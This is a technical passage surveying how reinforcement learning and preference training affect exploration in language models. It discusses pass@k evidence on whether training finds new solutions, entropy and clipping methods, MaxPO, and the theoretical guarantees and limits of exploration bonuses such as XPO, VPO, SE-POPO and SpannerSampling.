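*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy falls faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. It also links deeper entropy collapse to worse calibration, meaning the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well. A collapsed policy's probabilities are therefore a poor guide to what it still has to learn.

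### Whether training finds new solutions

A model can become more predictable and still solve as many problems, so researchers also compare pass@k before and after training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from base models (models before reinforcement learning) and from their trained versions. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

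The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on programming problems and problems with images.

They also tracked one 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a competition-level benchmark, and tested it on 821 others. Each cell in the table gives pass@1, then pass@256.

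| Training step | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9%, 67.2% | 10.2%, 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1%, 66.3% | 25.1%, 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6%, 65.3% | 27.1%, 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5%, 64.3% | 28.3%, 63.9% |

On the test problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps added only 3 points to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The effect on pass@256 also depended on the algorithm. In a comparison of six algorithms, three had slightly higher pass@256 on the test problems than the base model, though none differed from it by much more than 2 points.

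The trained model solved few problems that the base model could not. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. In a subset of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not and failed four that the base model had solved. Yue and colleagues also report that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

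The size of the network doesn't cause the limit. A 7-billion-parameter model scored above its own base model at every k after training on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, which included solutions from outside the smaller model's own samples.

### What many attempts can and cannot prove

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random, without any reasoning, would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Real models don't guess uniformly, but lucky guesses can still contribute to a high pass@1024 on such problems.

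Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in less than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after excluding problems the model could guess without reasoning, they found valid derivations from the base model in 5 of 6 clear cases and from the trained model in 4 of 6. Luck explains little of the base model's lead in the cases they checked. The programming results support this, since a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

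Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time will still fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. A pass@256 of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model can't solve the problem. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion strictly, as solving a problem that the base model cannot solve with any number of attempts. But a language model gives every token some probability. If it samples from its full vocabulary, it can in principle write any solution that fits its length limit, so strict expansion could never occur. Yue and colleagues accept that pass@k would be meaningless at astronomically large k and limit their claim to practical numbers of attempts.

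Exploration depends on how many answers are sampled for each problem during training. With groups of eight, ordinary training will rarely find a solution to a problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues report that on the Omni-MATH test problems, the base model's pass@256 is more than 40 points higher than trained models' pass@1. Better exploration could therefore help a great deal even if it only found answers that the base model could already write.

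### Longer training and earlier starting points

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning can uncover reasoning strategies that base models don't reach even under extensive sampling, disputing the view that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Several papers from 2026 suggest that whether training finds new strategies depends on when researchers measure and where training starts.

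*Ring-Zero* (2026) applies reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper interprets the early rise as the model becoming able to solve more problems, though it also describes the new reasoning patterns as dormant since pretraining. Yue and colleagues saw a similar but slight rise on MATH500, where pass@256 went from 96.2% to 97.2% and then fell to 95.4%.

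*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the same partly pretrained models with and without supervised fine-tuning first. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 with little or no gain at larger k, while reinforcement learning alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that supervised fine-tuning had already shown the model correct solutions to the same problems, leaving less to discover. This is plausible, but 32 attempts are too few to rule out a crossover at larger k, since Yue and colleagues often found one at tens or hundreds of attempts.

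A similar doubt applies to *KARL* (2026), which trained agents to answer questions by gathering information over many steps. After three rounds of training, the best of two attempts by the trained model scored higher than the best of 16 by its base model. *KARL* presents this as evidence of new ability, but the same result could occur if training only made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. For example, if training raised the success rate on a problem from 5% to 40%, the base model would succeed within 16 attempts 56% of the time, and the trained model within two attempts 64% of the time. The paper's report of solutions to previously unsolved prompts is better evidence, though the base model might have solved those prompts with more attempts.

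Other 2026 measurements support the sceptical view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems on which a 1.5-billion-parameter model's most likely answer was wrong before training and correct after it. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. However, these problems were not very hard for the base model, which solved them on 23.5% of single attempts. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting and structure, but accepts that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

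*What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. In its test of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a benchmark of 30 problems, that fall would amount to one problem, from 20 solved to 19.

These results make it likely that reinforcement learning mostly raises the frequency of solutions the model could already produce, especially when it starts from a model already trained on worked answers. They don't rule out finding new solutions in long runs or when starting from a model at an earlier stage of training. Either way, the practical problem is how to keep useful variety in the policy's samples.

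### More samples and higher temperatures

Raising the temperature does not recover all the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature at test time until its entropy matched the base model's. On one benchmark, raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens by probability, so it can't undo training that has ranked a good approach below many bad ones. Base models' output also became less coherent at temperatures above 1.

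Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight raised the trained model's pass@128 a little, although the base model still overtook it. In the same tests, a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because the penalty should keep the policy near the base model, which is more varied.

### Why an entropy term aims badly

Rewarding entropy is the obvious way to stop it from falling. Cui and colleagues tried this with several coefficients for the entropy bonus. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over other methods.

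The size of the vocabulary is part of the reason. With coefficient α, the best policy for a single choice gives each option a probability proportional to exp(r/α). Suppose one option earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, with α = 0.1. If there are two options, the policy picks the right one 99.995% of the time. If there are 128,000, about the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, it picks the right one only 15% of the time. Each wrong token gets very little probability, but together they get 85%.

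The effect also adds up over a long answer. If the objective sums the entropy of every token, then with a coefficient of 0.01, an extra 0.1 of entropy on each of 1,000 tokens adds as much to the objective as a correct answer. The policy can then raise its objective by choosing every token slightly more randomly.

The more basic fault is the one from the driving example: entropy ignores what the learner has already tried. Moving a small amount of probability δ from token a to token b raises entropy by about

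δ · log(π(a)/π(b)).

The entropy term gives the same push to a promising but untested step and to a spelling mistake that has failed a thousand times, if the model is equally unlikely to produce them. A count bonus for the mistake would shrink with every failure, but the entropy term's push towards it grows, because each failure lowers the mistake's probability.

A global entropy term also applies the same coefficient to every prompt, and no single coefficient suits them all. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that easy problems benefit when the policy concentrates on its usual answer, while the policy needs to keep its randomness on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

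*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses entropy more selectively. It found that entropy is often high at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks its own work. The method adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage and treats that term as a fixed number during training. The policy therefore learns more from tokens where its entropy was high, but gets no direct reward for raising its entropy. This removes much of the incentive to produce nonsense, though high entropy can still mean only that several phrasings are equally good.

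### Changing the clipping rule

PPO and GRPO limit how much a token's probability can change in response to one batch of answers. For a token with a positive advantage, the training signal stops once its new probability exceeds a set multiple of the old one, usually 1.2. The limit hardly matters for a token that already has a probability of 90%, since it can't grow by 20%. But a token at 0.1% that grows by 20% on each of ten batches reaches only about 0.6%.

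DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, raises the upper limit to 1.28, so the same token could reach 1.2% after ten batches. Unlike an entropy term, this change helps only tokens that the policy has already sampled in an answer that scored above average.

Cui and colleagues compared the raised limit with two methods that act on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov excludes a small random share of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. The table gives average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks.

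| Method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with raised limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The raised limit helped early in training, but those runs later became unstable and their scores fell. The two covariance methods kept entropy steadier. These scores measure typical accuracy, so they don't show whether the models solved a wider range of problems. In the six-algorithm comparison by Yue and colleagues, DAPO had the lowest pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, at 67.0% compared with 69.1% for the base model.

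### Training on pass@k itself

One can also train the policy to maximise pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct, instead of adding a term for randomness. For K = 8, raising the success rate of a single attempt by one percentage point adds about 7 points to pass@8 when that rate is 2%, but only 0.06 points when it is 50%. The objective therefore gives more weight to problems that the model rarely solves, and rewards it little for concentrating further on those it already solves often.

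*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) develops a version called MaxPO. It samples a larger group of answers and considers every way to draw K of them. An answer's advantage is the average result of draws that include it minus the average result of draws that leave it out. For eight answers and K = 4, the formula gives correct answers the following advantages.

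| Correct answers among eight | GRPO | MaxPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0 |

When six of the eight answers in a group are correct, GRPO still updates the model, but MaxPO doesn't, because any four answers drawn from that group include a correct one.

An earlier method for the same objective gave every answer an advantage of zero or more, which made its updates noisier. MaxPO's advantages sum to zero in every group, which cut the variance of the updates by 77% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. MaxPO's average pass@256 over five mathematics benchmarks was 2.4% higher than the earlier method's on that model and 5.2% higher on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Takashiro and colleagues also report better results than with GRPO. If all eight answers are wrong, however, MaxPO gives each an advantage of zero, as GRPO does, so it preserves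 rare successes once they occur but doesn't help produce the first one.

### Published training recipes

According to Yang and colleagues, PPO and GRPO dominate current training pipelines. Neither algorithm includes an exploration bonus. Cui and colleagues observe that most recent work on reasoning also leaves out entropy terms and KL penalties, because they are hard to tune or reduce performance. DAPO's recipe raises the clipping limit, drops the KL penalty and samples problems dynamically. Yue and colleagues found that dynamic sampling needs roughly three to six times as many answers per batch as other algorithms.

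Some developers refresh the training data between stages. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1's developers collected correct answers from a model partway through reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the base model on them and then ran reinforcement learning again. Mistral used online preference training for its small model Ministral 3. The smaller Qwen3 models learned from the outputs of larger ones that had gone through reinforcement learning. These steps can give a model better examples or more recent feedback, but they don't reward a response for being unfamiliar.

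## Proofs that preference training needs a bonus

Online DPO finds new responses only through the randomness of its own sampling. Xie and colleagues prove that this can make it extremely slow, even for a prompt with only two possible responses. For every β below about 0.087, they show that there is a reference model with which all the policies online DPO produces can stay at least 1/8 below the optimum of the KL-penalised objective for up to

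½ · exp(1/(8β))

rounds, with one comparison per round. The probability of such a failure doesn't vanish as β gets smaller. The formula gives about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, which is harmless, but about 260 at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01.

### A better response that never comes up

The cause is that the reference model almost never produces the better response. Suppose that response has a reward of 1, the usual one has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives the better one with probability e^(−12.5), or about 1 in 268,000. At β = 0.01, moving nearly all the probability onto the better response adds a KL penalty of only 0.01 × 12.5 = 0.125, so the optimum scores about 0.875 higher than the reference model. Online DPO draws two responses per round, so after 134,000 rounds there is still a 37% chance that it has never drawn the better one.

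Until the policy samples a different response, the rater compares the usual response with itself. The two terms in the DPO loss then cancel, and the loss is log 2 for every policy, so training on the labels doesn't change the policy. Neither larger batches from each policy nor an offline dataset sampled from the reference model solves this.

Most reference models are more helpful than the one in this worst case. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) restates the bound using a coverage coefficient, the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses y. This is roughly the number of samples one must draw from the reference model to get a good response by chance. In the worst case, the number of labels online DPO needs is at least roughly the smaller of this coefficient and exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the range of the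 rewards.

In the earlier table with responses A, B and C, C has a probability of 58.6% under the optimum at β = 0.2 and 0.1% under the reference model, so the coefficient is 586. Passive sampling would produce C after about 500 rounds on average, which many labelling budgets could cover. The case for a bonus is strong only when the coefficient is much larger than the number of labels one can afford.

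### How XPO adds optimism

Xie and colleagues propose exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) as a remedy. It starts from the reference model with no data and repeats three steps.

1. For a new prompt, sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference model.
2. Ask a rater which is better, and add the labelled pair to the dataset.
3. Choose the policy π that minimises the DPO loss on all pairs so far plus α · Σ log π(ỹ), where the sum runs over all the responses ỹ that came from the reference model.

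The third step of XPO is a one-line change to online DPO. It adds a term, weighted by α, that falls when the policy makes the reference model's responses less probable. At the end, XPO keeps the best policy from any round, which one can identify with separate validation data.

Nothing in this term measures uncertainty, so it is not obvious why it should count as optimism. The explanation comes from the formula for the optimal policy. If π is optimal for some reward r, then every response y to a prompt satisfies

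V = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where V is the value of the optimum and is the same for all responses. Take an ordinary response and hold its reward fixed. The less probable π makes it, the larger V has to be. A policy that avoids ordinary responses therefore acts as if something much better were available.

Suppose the only responses are A, with a reference probability of 99.9%, and C, with 0.1%. At β = 0.2, a policy that gives each 50% is optimal if C is worth 1.38 points more than A. If a rater then prefers A to C, the DPO loss on that pair is 1.61, compared with 0.69 for a policy that treats the two as equally good. If raters keep preferring A, training therefore lowers C's probability again, while repeated wins for C confirm the optimistic guess. The method needs no explicit error estimate because the DPO loss counteracts the bonus only where there are informative labels.

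Before anyone has compared C with A, the DPO loss is flat, and even a tiny α pushes the policy as far from A as possible. XPO therefore needs a limit on the allowed policies. If no response can be more than e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable as it is under the reference model, C can rise from 0.1% to 14.8%. It then appears about once in seven rounds instead of once in 500.

The second response comes from the reference model because drawing both from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring. Xie and colleagues warn that this can happen when β is small, even if the reference model has good coverage. It might happen if the policy has moved nearly all its probability to a bad response, since most comparisons would then be between that response and itself, which can't show that it is bad.

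### What the guarantee requires

The proof resembles the one for UCB1. Write r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the reward that a policy implies. Its shortfall from the optimum is exactly

β · E_ref[log π − log π*] + E_π[r̂ − r] − E_ref[r̂ − r],

where E_ref and E_π are averages over responses from the reference model and from π. The bonus keeps the first term low. The other two terms together are the error in the implied reward gap between the policy's own responses and those of the reference model, and XPO collects labels on exactly such pairs. Whenever the policy is much worse than it appears, the next labels therefore tend to expose the error.

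The remaining danger is that the policy keeps moving to new kinds of response and makes new errors on each. Xie and colleagues limit this with a quantity called coverability. It is the smallest number C for which some single distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any allowed policy gives it. With two responses, C is at most 2, because a distribution can give each response probability 1/2. This holds however rarely the reference model produces the better response, whereas the coverage coefficient in the same problem can be in the hundreds of thousands.

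After T rounds, the shortfall of the best policy is then, with high probability, at most of the order of

(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C · log|Π| / T),

leaving out logarithms of T. Here |Π| is the number of allowed policies, and V_max/β is the most by which log(π/π_ref) may differ from zero. The theorem sets α in proportion to β/√T, so the bonus has less weight in longer runs. Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many labels. Most importantly, the bound has no factor of exp(1/β), so at small β XPO provably beats online DPO on the two-response problem.

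The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the allowed policies include the optimum, and that training finds the exact minimum of the objective in every round. The last assumption is doubtful because the bonus makes the objective non-convex, so gradient descent can stop at a point that isn't the minimum. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as β approaches zero, which is also where online DPO most needs help.

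Coverability can also be very large. In general, it can be as high as the number of possible responses, which is about 10⁵¹⁰ for a hundred tokens. It is much smaller if the allowed policies are similar enough for one distribution to cover them all. A network flexible enough to write very many unrelated kinds of nonsense might have to try a lot of them, because the bonus only pushes the policy away from ordinary responses and doesn't specify which others to try.

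### Two methods from the same month

Two other groups published nearly the same idea in May 2024. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, start from the reward instead of the policy. Their method, VPO, looks for a reward function that fits the labels and gives the best policy a high value. Raising every reward equally would increase this value without changing the fit, so Cen and colleagues require the average reward to be zero under a fixed "calibration" policy. The value then equals −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from the calibration policy, so VPO also lowers the probability of a fixed set of ordinary responses.

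Cen and colleagues also adapt VPO to offline data, where they make it pessimistic by reversing the sign of the term. The term then raises the probability of the calibration responses. If the calibration policy is the reference model, the term further penalizes moving away from that model.

For online training, they assume that rewards are linear in d features, with a weight vector of length at most B. Regret then grows no faster than

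exp(2B + B/β) · √(κdT),

up to logarithms, where κ is the largest ratio between the calibration policy's and the reference model's probability for the same response. The growth with √T matches the standard result for UCB methods. But with B = 1, the exponential factor is about 160,000 at β = 0.1 and 2 × 10⁴⁴ at β = 0.01. VPO may do far better than its bound, but the proof doesn't establish that it escapes the slow learning of online DPO at small β.

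Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) use a similar term in SELM, the method presented in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. They divide a preference dataset into three parts and train on one part at a time. For each prompt, the current model writes a response, and a small ranking model compares it with the two already in the dataset. The best and worst of the three form the training pair. After each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference model, so the next bonus pushes the policy away from what it has just learned to write rather than from what the original model tended to write.

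Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO favours unfamiliar responses indiscriminately, whereas their term steers the policy away from responses with low implied reward. Their theorem defines a low-reward policy by starting from any policy π and minimising the implied reward r̂, with a KL penalty for moving away from π. The solution is π · exp(−r̂/β) = π · (π_ref/π) = π_ref. The theorem therefore establishes only that the term makes the reference model's responses less likely, which is already clear from the term's formula. Which other responses gain probability depends on the labels and on how the network generalises.

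The first version of their paper had no regret bound. The second version proves one, using Xie and colleagues' technique, for a variant of the algorithm that is closer to XPO than the one they ran. The proof assumes that |log(π/π_ref)| is at most some limit L, and the bound contains a factor of exp(L). In the two-response problem at β = 0.01, the optimal policy makes the rare response about e^12.5 times as probable as π_ref does, so L must be at least 12.5 and the factor at least 268,000. The bound therefore doesn't show an advantage over online DPO in that problem either.

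| Method | Lowers the probability of | Pairs for labelling | Exponential factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Responses from the reference model | One from the policy, one from the reference model | exp(2R_max) |
| VPO | Responses from a calibration policy | Two from the policy | exp(2B + B/β) |
| SELM | Responses from the previous stage's model | Best and worst of one new and two stored responses | exp(L), for a variant |

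### When one response is much better than another

XPO avoids the factor of exp(1/β), but its bound on the shortfall still grows exponentially with the reward range. The bound scales with exp(2R_max)/√T, so the number of labels needed grows with exp(4R_max). This factor is about 55 for a range of 1, 5 × 10⁸ for a range of 5 and 2 × 10¹⁷ for a range of 10. Xie and colleagues called exponential growth intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model because every earlier guarantee had it.

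Chen and colleagues prove that it is avoidable. It arises because XPO takes the second response in every pair from the reference model, the weak opponent they warn about, so the preference labels become less informative as the policy improves.

Suppose one response is 9 points better than the reference model's usual response and another is 10 points better. Against the usual response, they win 99.988% and 99.995% of comparisons, and separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 81,000 labels. Against another response that is 9 points better than the usual one, they win 50% and 73% of comparisons, and about 19 labels are enough.

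The SE-POPO algorithm therefore changes the opponent during training. It first trains a policy against the reference model for a fixed number of rounds. The resulting policy becomes the opponent for the next stage, and this repeats for about R_max stages. The opponent stays fixed within each stage, which prevents training from drifting into comparing the policy's latest responses only with one another.

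SE-POPO also uses a different bonus, which favours policies with a high predicted win rate against the current opponent rather than policies that imply a high reward. If a response is predicted to be 5 points better than the opponent's, its predicted win rate is 99.3%. At 10 points better, the win rate is 99.995%, so the bonus is almost the same. A bonus on reward would be twice as large for the 10-point prediction, even though it would be hard to distinguish the two predictions through comparisons with this opponent.

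The proof works by steps of roughly constant size. In each stage, the policy learns to beat the opponent almost as often as the best response would. If the best response is far ahead of the opponent, it wins nearly always, so the new policy must also win well over half the time and be better by at least some fixed amount. After enough stages, the opponent is good enough for win rates to be informative about reward. Chen and colleagues show that when a response y is at most 1 point better than the opponent's response y′,

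r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)],

where y* is the best response. A small shortfall in win rate then guarantees a small shortfall in reward, without an exponential factor.

In total, SE-POPO needs on the order of

d · R_max⁷ · log|R| / ε²

labels to come within ε of the best policy, where d is the number of features and |R| the number of candidate reward functions. For a reward range of 10, the factor R_max⁷ is 10⁷, compared with 2 × 10¹⁷ for exp(4R_max). Neither figure includes constants, so they show how the requirements grow and don't predict the number of labels for a real model.

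The main theorem assumes that win rates are linear in known features. In the Bradley–Terry model, however, the win rate is an S-shaped function of the reward gap, though Chen and colleagues do extend the result beyond linear win rates. They also require β to shrink faster than 1/√T, so the KL penalty almost disappears in a long run. This is reasonable when every round adds genuine preference labels, but it would be dangerous with a frozen reward model.

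The part of the bonus that requires fresh samples from the policy being trained is dropped to save computing time. The remaining term again lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, but the incentive to do so levels off once those responses are rare enough. The error from this shortcut is at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so it is small when β is small.

*$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds an explicit uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward and allows penalties other than the KL divergence. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), by contrast, presents a guarantee without a bonus. Other critics argue that terms like XPO's can cancel out.

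### The cost of finding responses

All these guarantees count labels and ignore the computing time needed to find the responses worth labelling. Foster and colleagues count both. They study a simplified language model whose policies have the form

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β),

where φ(y) is a list of d features and training adjusts only the weights θ. This resembles fine-tuning just the last layer of a network. The learner may sample from any such policy, but it sees the features of a response only after sampling it.

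They prove that an algorithm must either ask for labels on at least an eighth of all possible responses or, in the worst case, draw a number of samples of at least the order of

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), coverage coefficient}.

With many features and a small β, the coverage coefficient is usually the smallest of the three. No bonus can avoid this limit. In the example behind the proof, a single hidden response has a high reward, and a policy will rarely produce it unless θ already points almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can try directions at random, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the dimension d, or it can keep sampling from the reference model until the response turns up.

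XPO's guarantee doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that a separate procedure minimizes the objective. Foster and colleagues prove that this minimization can be intractable. Their second lower bound covers every algorithm that collects labels only on samples from policies π_θ, including online DPO, XPO and VPO. No such algorithm can always succeed with both a polynomial number of labels and a polynomial running time, even if the running time is also allowed to grow with exp(1/β). Good coverage therefore doesn't guarantee that these methods are fast.

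The proof encodes a hard logic puzzle in the features, so that the policy gives nearly all its probability to a useless response unless θ solves much of the puzzle. It relies on the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard but unproven conjecture that certain puzzles of this kind take exponential time to solve. Fine-tuning a real model does not have to resemble such a puzzle, so gradient descent may still work well with XPO's objective. But unless the conjecture is false, nobody can prove that it always will.

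### Choosing what to label instead of changing the loss

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and runs in polynomial time when coverage is good. It uses extra computation for sampling and adds no bonus to the training loss.

In its first phase, the algorithm draws many pairs of responses from the reference model, computes the difference v between the features of each pair, and calculates √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ summarises the pairs already labelled. This is the elliptical bonus from linear bandits, but the algorithm uses it only as a filter. It sends a pair for labelling if the bonus exceeds a threshold and otherwise discards it. Each labelled pair lowers the bonus for similar pairs, so the total number of labels stays limited even if the algorithm draws millions of samples.

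In the second phase, SpannerSampling fits a reward model and labels more pairs. One response in each pair comes directly from the reference model. The other is also drawn from the reference model, but the algorithm accepts candidates with a probability proportional to exp(r̂/β), so those with high estimated rewards pass more often. If a candidate's features are still too unfamiliar, the algorithm ignores the reward estimate. It therefore seeks out unfamiliar responses when choosing what to label, but avoids relying on their estimated rewards when generating responses.

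The number of labels grows with d² and doesn't depend on the coverage coefficient, although the number of samples does, in line with the lower bound. The finished policy also takes a lot of computation to use, because it has to search through samples from the reference model for every answer. With a coverage coefficient of 586 and 1,000 rounds in the second phase, the settings in the proof require more than a million samples per answer. A practical version would need much smaller constants or a way to train the network on the results of the search.

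### How far beyond the reference model

Xie and colleagues hoped that deliberate exploration would let language models go beyond what the reference model covers and perhaps beyond human ability, but the results on computation narrow this hope considerably. If a developer can obtain 20,000 labels and a billion samples, passive exploration may already find responses with a coverage coefficient of a few thousand. At a coefficient of 10²⁰, the lower bound implies that no algorithm in this framework can feasibly solve the hardest problems. A bonus or a filter can help most between these extremes, where good responses are too rare to appear among the labelled samples but do occur among all the samples the model can generate.

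This range can still include valuable responses. In the earlier example, a model wrote a correct 40-step proof about once in 7,500 attempts. If it instead got each step right only half the time, it would succeed about once in 10¹² attempts, and sampling whole proofs would no longer be feasible.

Foster and colleagues show that exploring step by step can remove this exponential growth. Their second algorithm returns to informative partial responses and learns from there, as Go-Explore returned to saved positions in a game. Its running time depends on the largest ratio π*/π_ref for any single step rather than the ratio for the whole proof. In the harder example, the single-step ratio is about 2 and the whole-proof ratio is about 10¹². The guarantee needs the stronger assumption that the same kind of linear policy can represent the optimum at every step. Foster and colleagues regard the result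 as a proof of concept, because the algorithm otherwise needs far more resources than SpannerSampling.

The lower bounds also assume that the features φ stay fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the whole network, so learning to write one good response may make a related one far more likely before the model has ever sampled it. The theorems don't cover this possibility, which may be the best remaining reason to expect that a trained model can find responses its reference model would almost never produce.

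## Proofs that the bonus is unnecessary or cancels out

Most bonuses for preference training are based on the idea that, among the reward functions that fit the labels, training should favour those under which the best possible policy scores highly. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove that the basic form of this bonus leads to the same policies as training without it. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* argues separately that ordinary sampling already explores enough under a strong enough KL penalty. Neither result contradicts the proof that online DPO can be extremely slow.

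### How the bonus disappears

In the version that Li and colleagues analyse, each round of training first fits a reward model by minimising

(Bradley–Terry loss) − κ · V(r),

where κ sets the size of the bonus and V(r) is the highest KL-penalised score that any policy can achieve if r is the true reward. The policy then maximises r with the usual KL penalty.

By the earlier derivation of the optimal policy, this highest score is

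V(r) = β log Z, with Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)],

where E_ref is an average over the reference model's responses. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, V is 0.73 at β = 0.2. If we add 10 to all three rewards, V rises to 10.73, but every predicted preference and the best policy stay the same. Training could increase the bonus forever in this way without making the policy explore anything. The combined loss doesn't even have a minimum until something fixes this free shift.

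Li and colleagues write the reward as β log(π/π_ref), as DPO does. Z is then the sum of π_ref · π/π_ref over all responses, which is the sum of π and equals 1. V = β log Z is therefore 0 for every policy, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

Other ways of fixing the shift give the bonus an effect. In the earlier XPO example, the reference model gives response A a probability of 99.9% and C 0.1%. At β = 0.2, an even split between them is optimal if C's reward is 1.38 higher than A's. In the DPO form, A's reward is −0.14, C's is 1.24 and V is 0. If we instead hold A's reward at 0, C's is 1.38 and V is 0.14. V is 0 for the reference model's own policy in both cases, so the bonus favours the move towards C only when we measure rewards relative to a fixed response. The lemma shows only that a bonus on V needs such a fixed response, not that optimism fails under a KL penalty.

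### Penalties other than KL

Li and colleagues next replace the KL penalty with β · E_ref[f(u)], where u = π/π_ref and f is a function that measures how far apart the two models are. If we again write the reward in terms of the policy, the bonus becomes

β · E_ref[u · f′(u) − f(u)].

For the usual KL penalty, the supposed bonus is a constant. For the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), it is −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), a second penalty for leaving the reference model. For the Hellinger distance, it is proportional to E_ref[√u], apart from a constant, and this average is 1 at the reference model and 0.73 for the even split between A and C. In the last two cases, the bonus pulls the policy back towards responses it already gives.

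Whether the bonus favours C also depends on the shift. Under the forward KL penalty, with A's reward held at 0, V rises by 0.31β when the policy moves from the reference model to the even split, so the bonus favours C again.

The most general version of the result is too broad. Li and colleagues claim that the bonus draws the policy to the reference model whenever u · f″(u) is monotone, and they include Pearson's χ², for which f(u) = (u − 1)². In their proof, they find the policy where the slope of the bonus is zero, but for χ² the bonus is at its minimum there. The bonus is β(E_ref[u²] − 1), which is 0 at the reference model and about 249β for the even split, so it pushes the policy strongly towards C.

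### How existing methods keep their bonus

The cancellation lemma doesn't apply to SELM, VPO or XPO, because each has a reference point for the reward, which the basic form lacks. SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference model's responses from V, so a shift in the reward cancels out of the difference. VPO requires the average reward to be zero under a calibration policy. XPO's analysis compares V with the true reward of responses that the reference model produced.

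Li and colleagues accept that these methods work in practice, but object that the derivations rely on the logarithm in the KL divergence and don't extend to other penalties. They also point out that VPO's implementation replaces the calibration policy's responses with those that lost comparisons, whose average reward need not be zero. One can set the average to zero on any fixed set of responses, which makes this problem less serious, but the losing responses change as the policy changes, so the zero point moves during training.

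### A corrected bonus

To replace V, Li and colleagues first state what a bonus should do. Its push towards a response should be weaker the more often earlier policies sampled that response. Since nobody can compute the combined distribution of all earlier policies directly, they use the reference model in its place. Their general exploratory bonus, GEB, keeps the formula

β · E_ref[u · f′(u) − f(u)],

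but u no longer has to be π/π_ref. It can be any function that decreases as π rises and stays above a small threshold, and some functions that also depend on π_ref qualify. Under the usual KL penalty, the formula reduces to β · (E_ref[u] − 1), so the bonus is simply the average of u over the reference model's responses.

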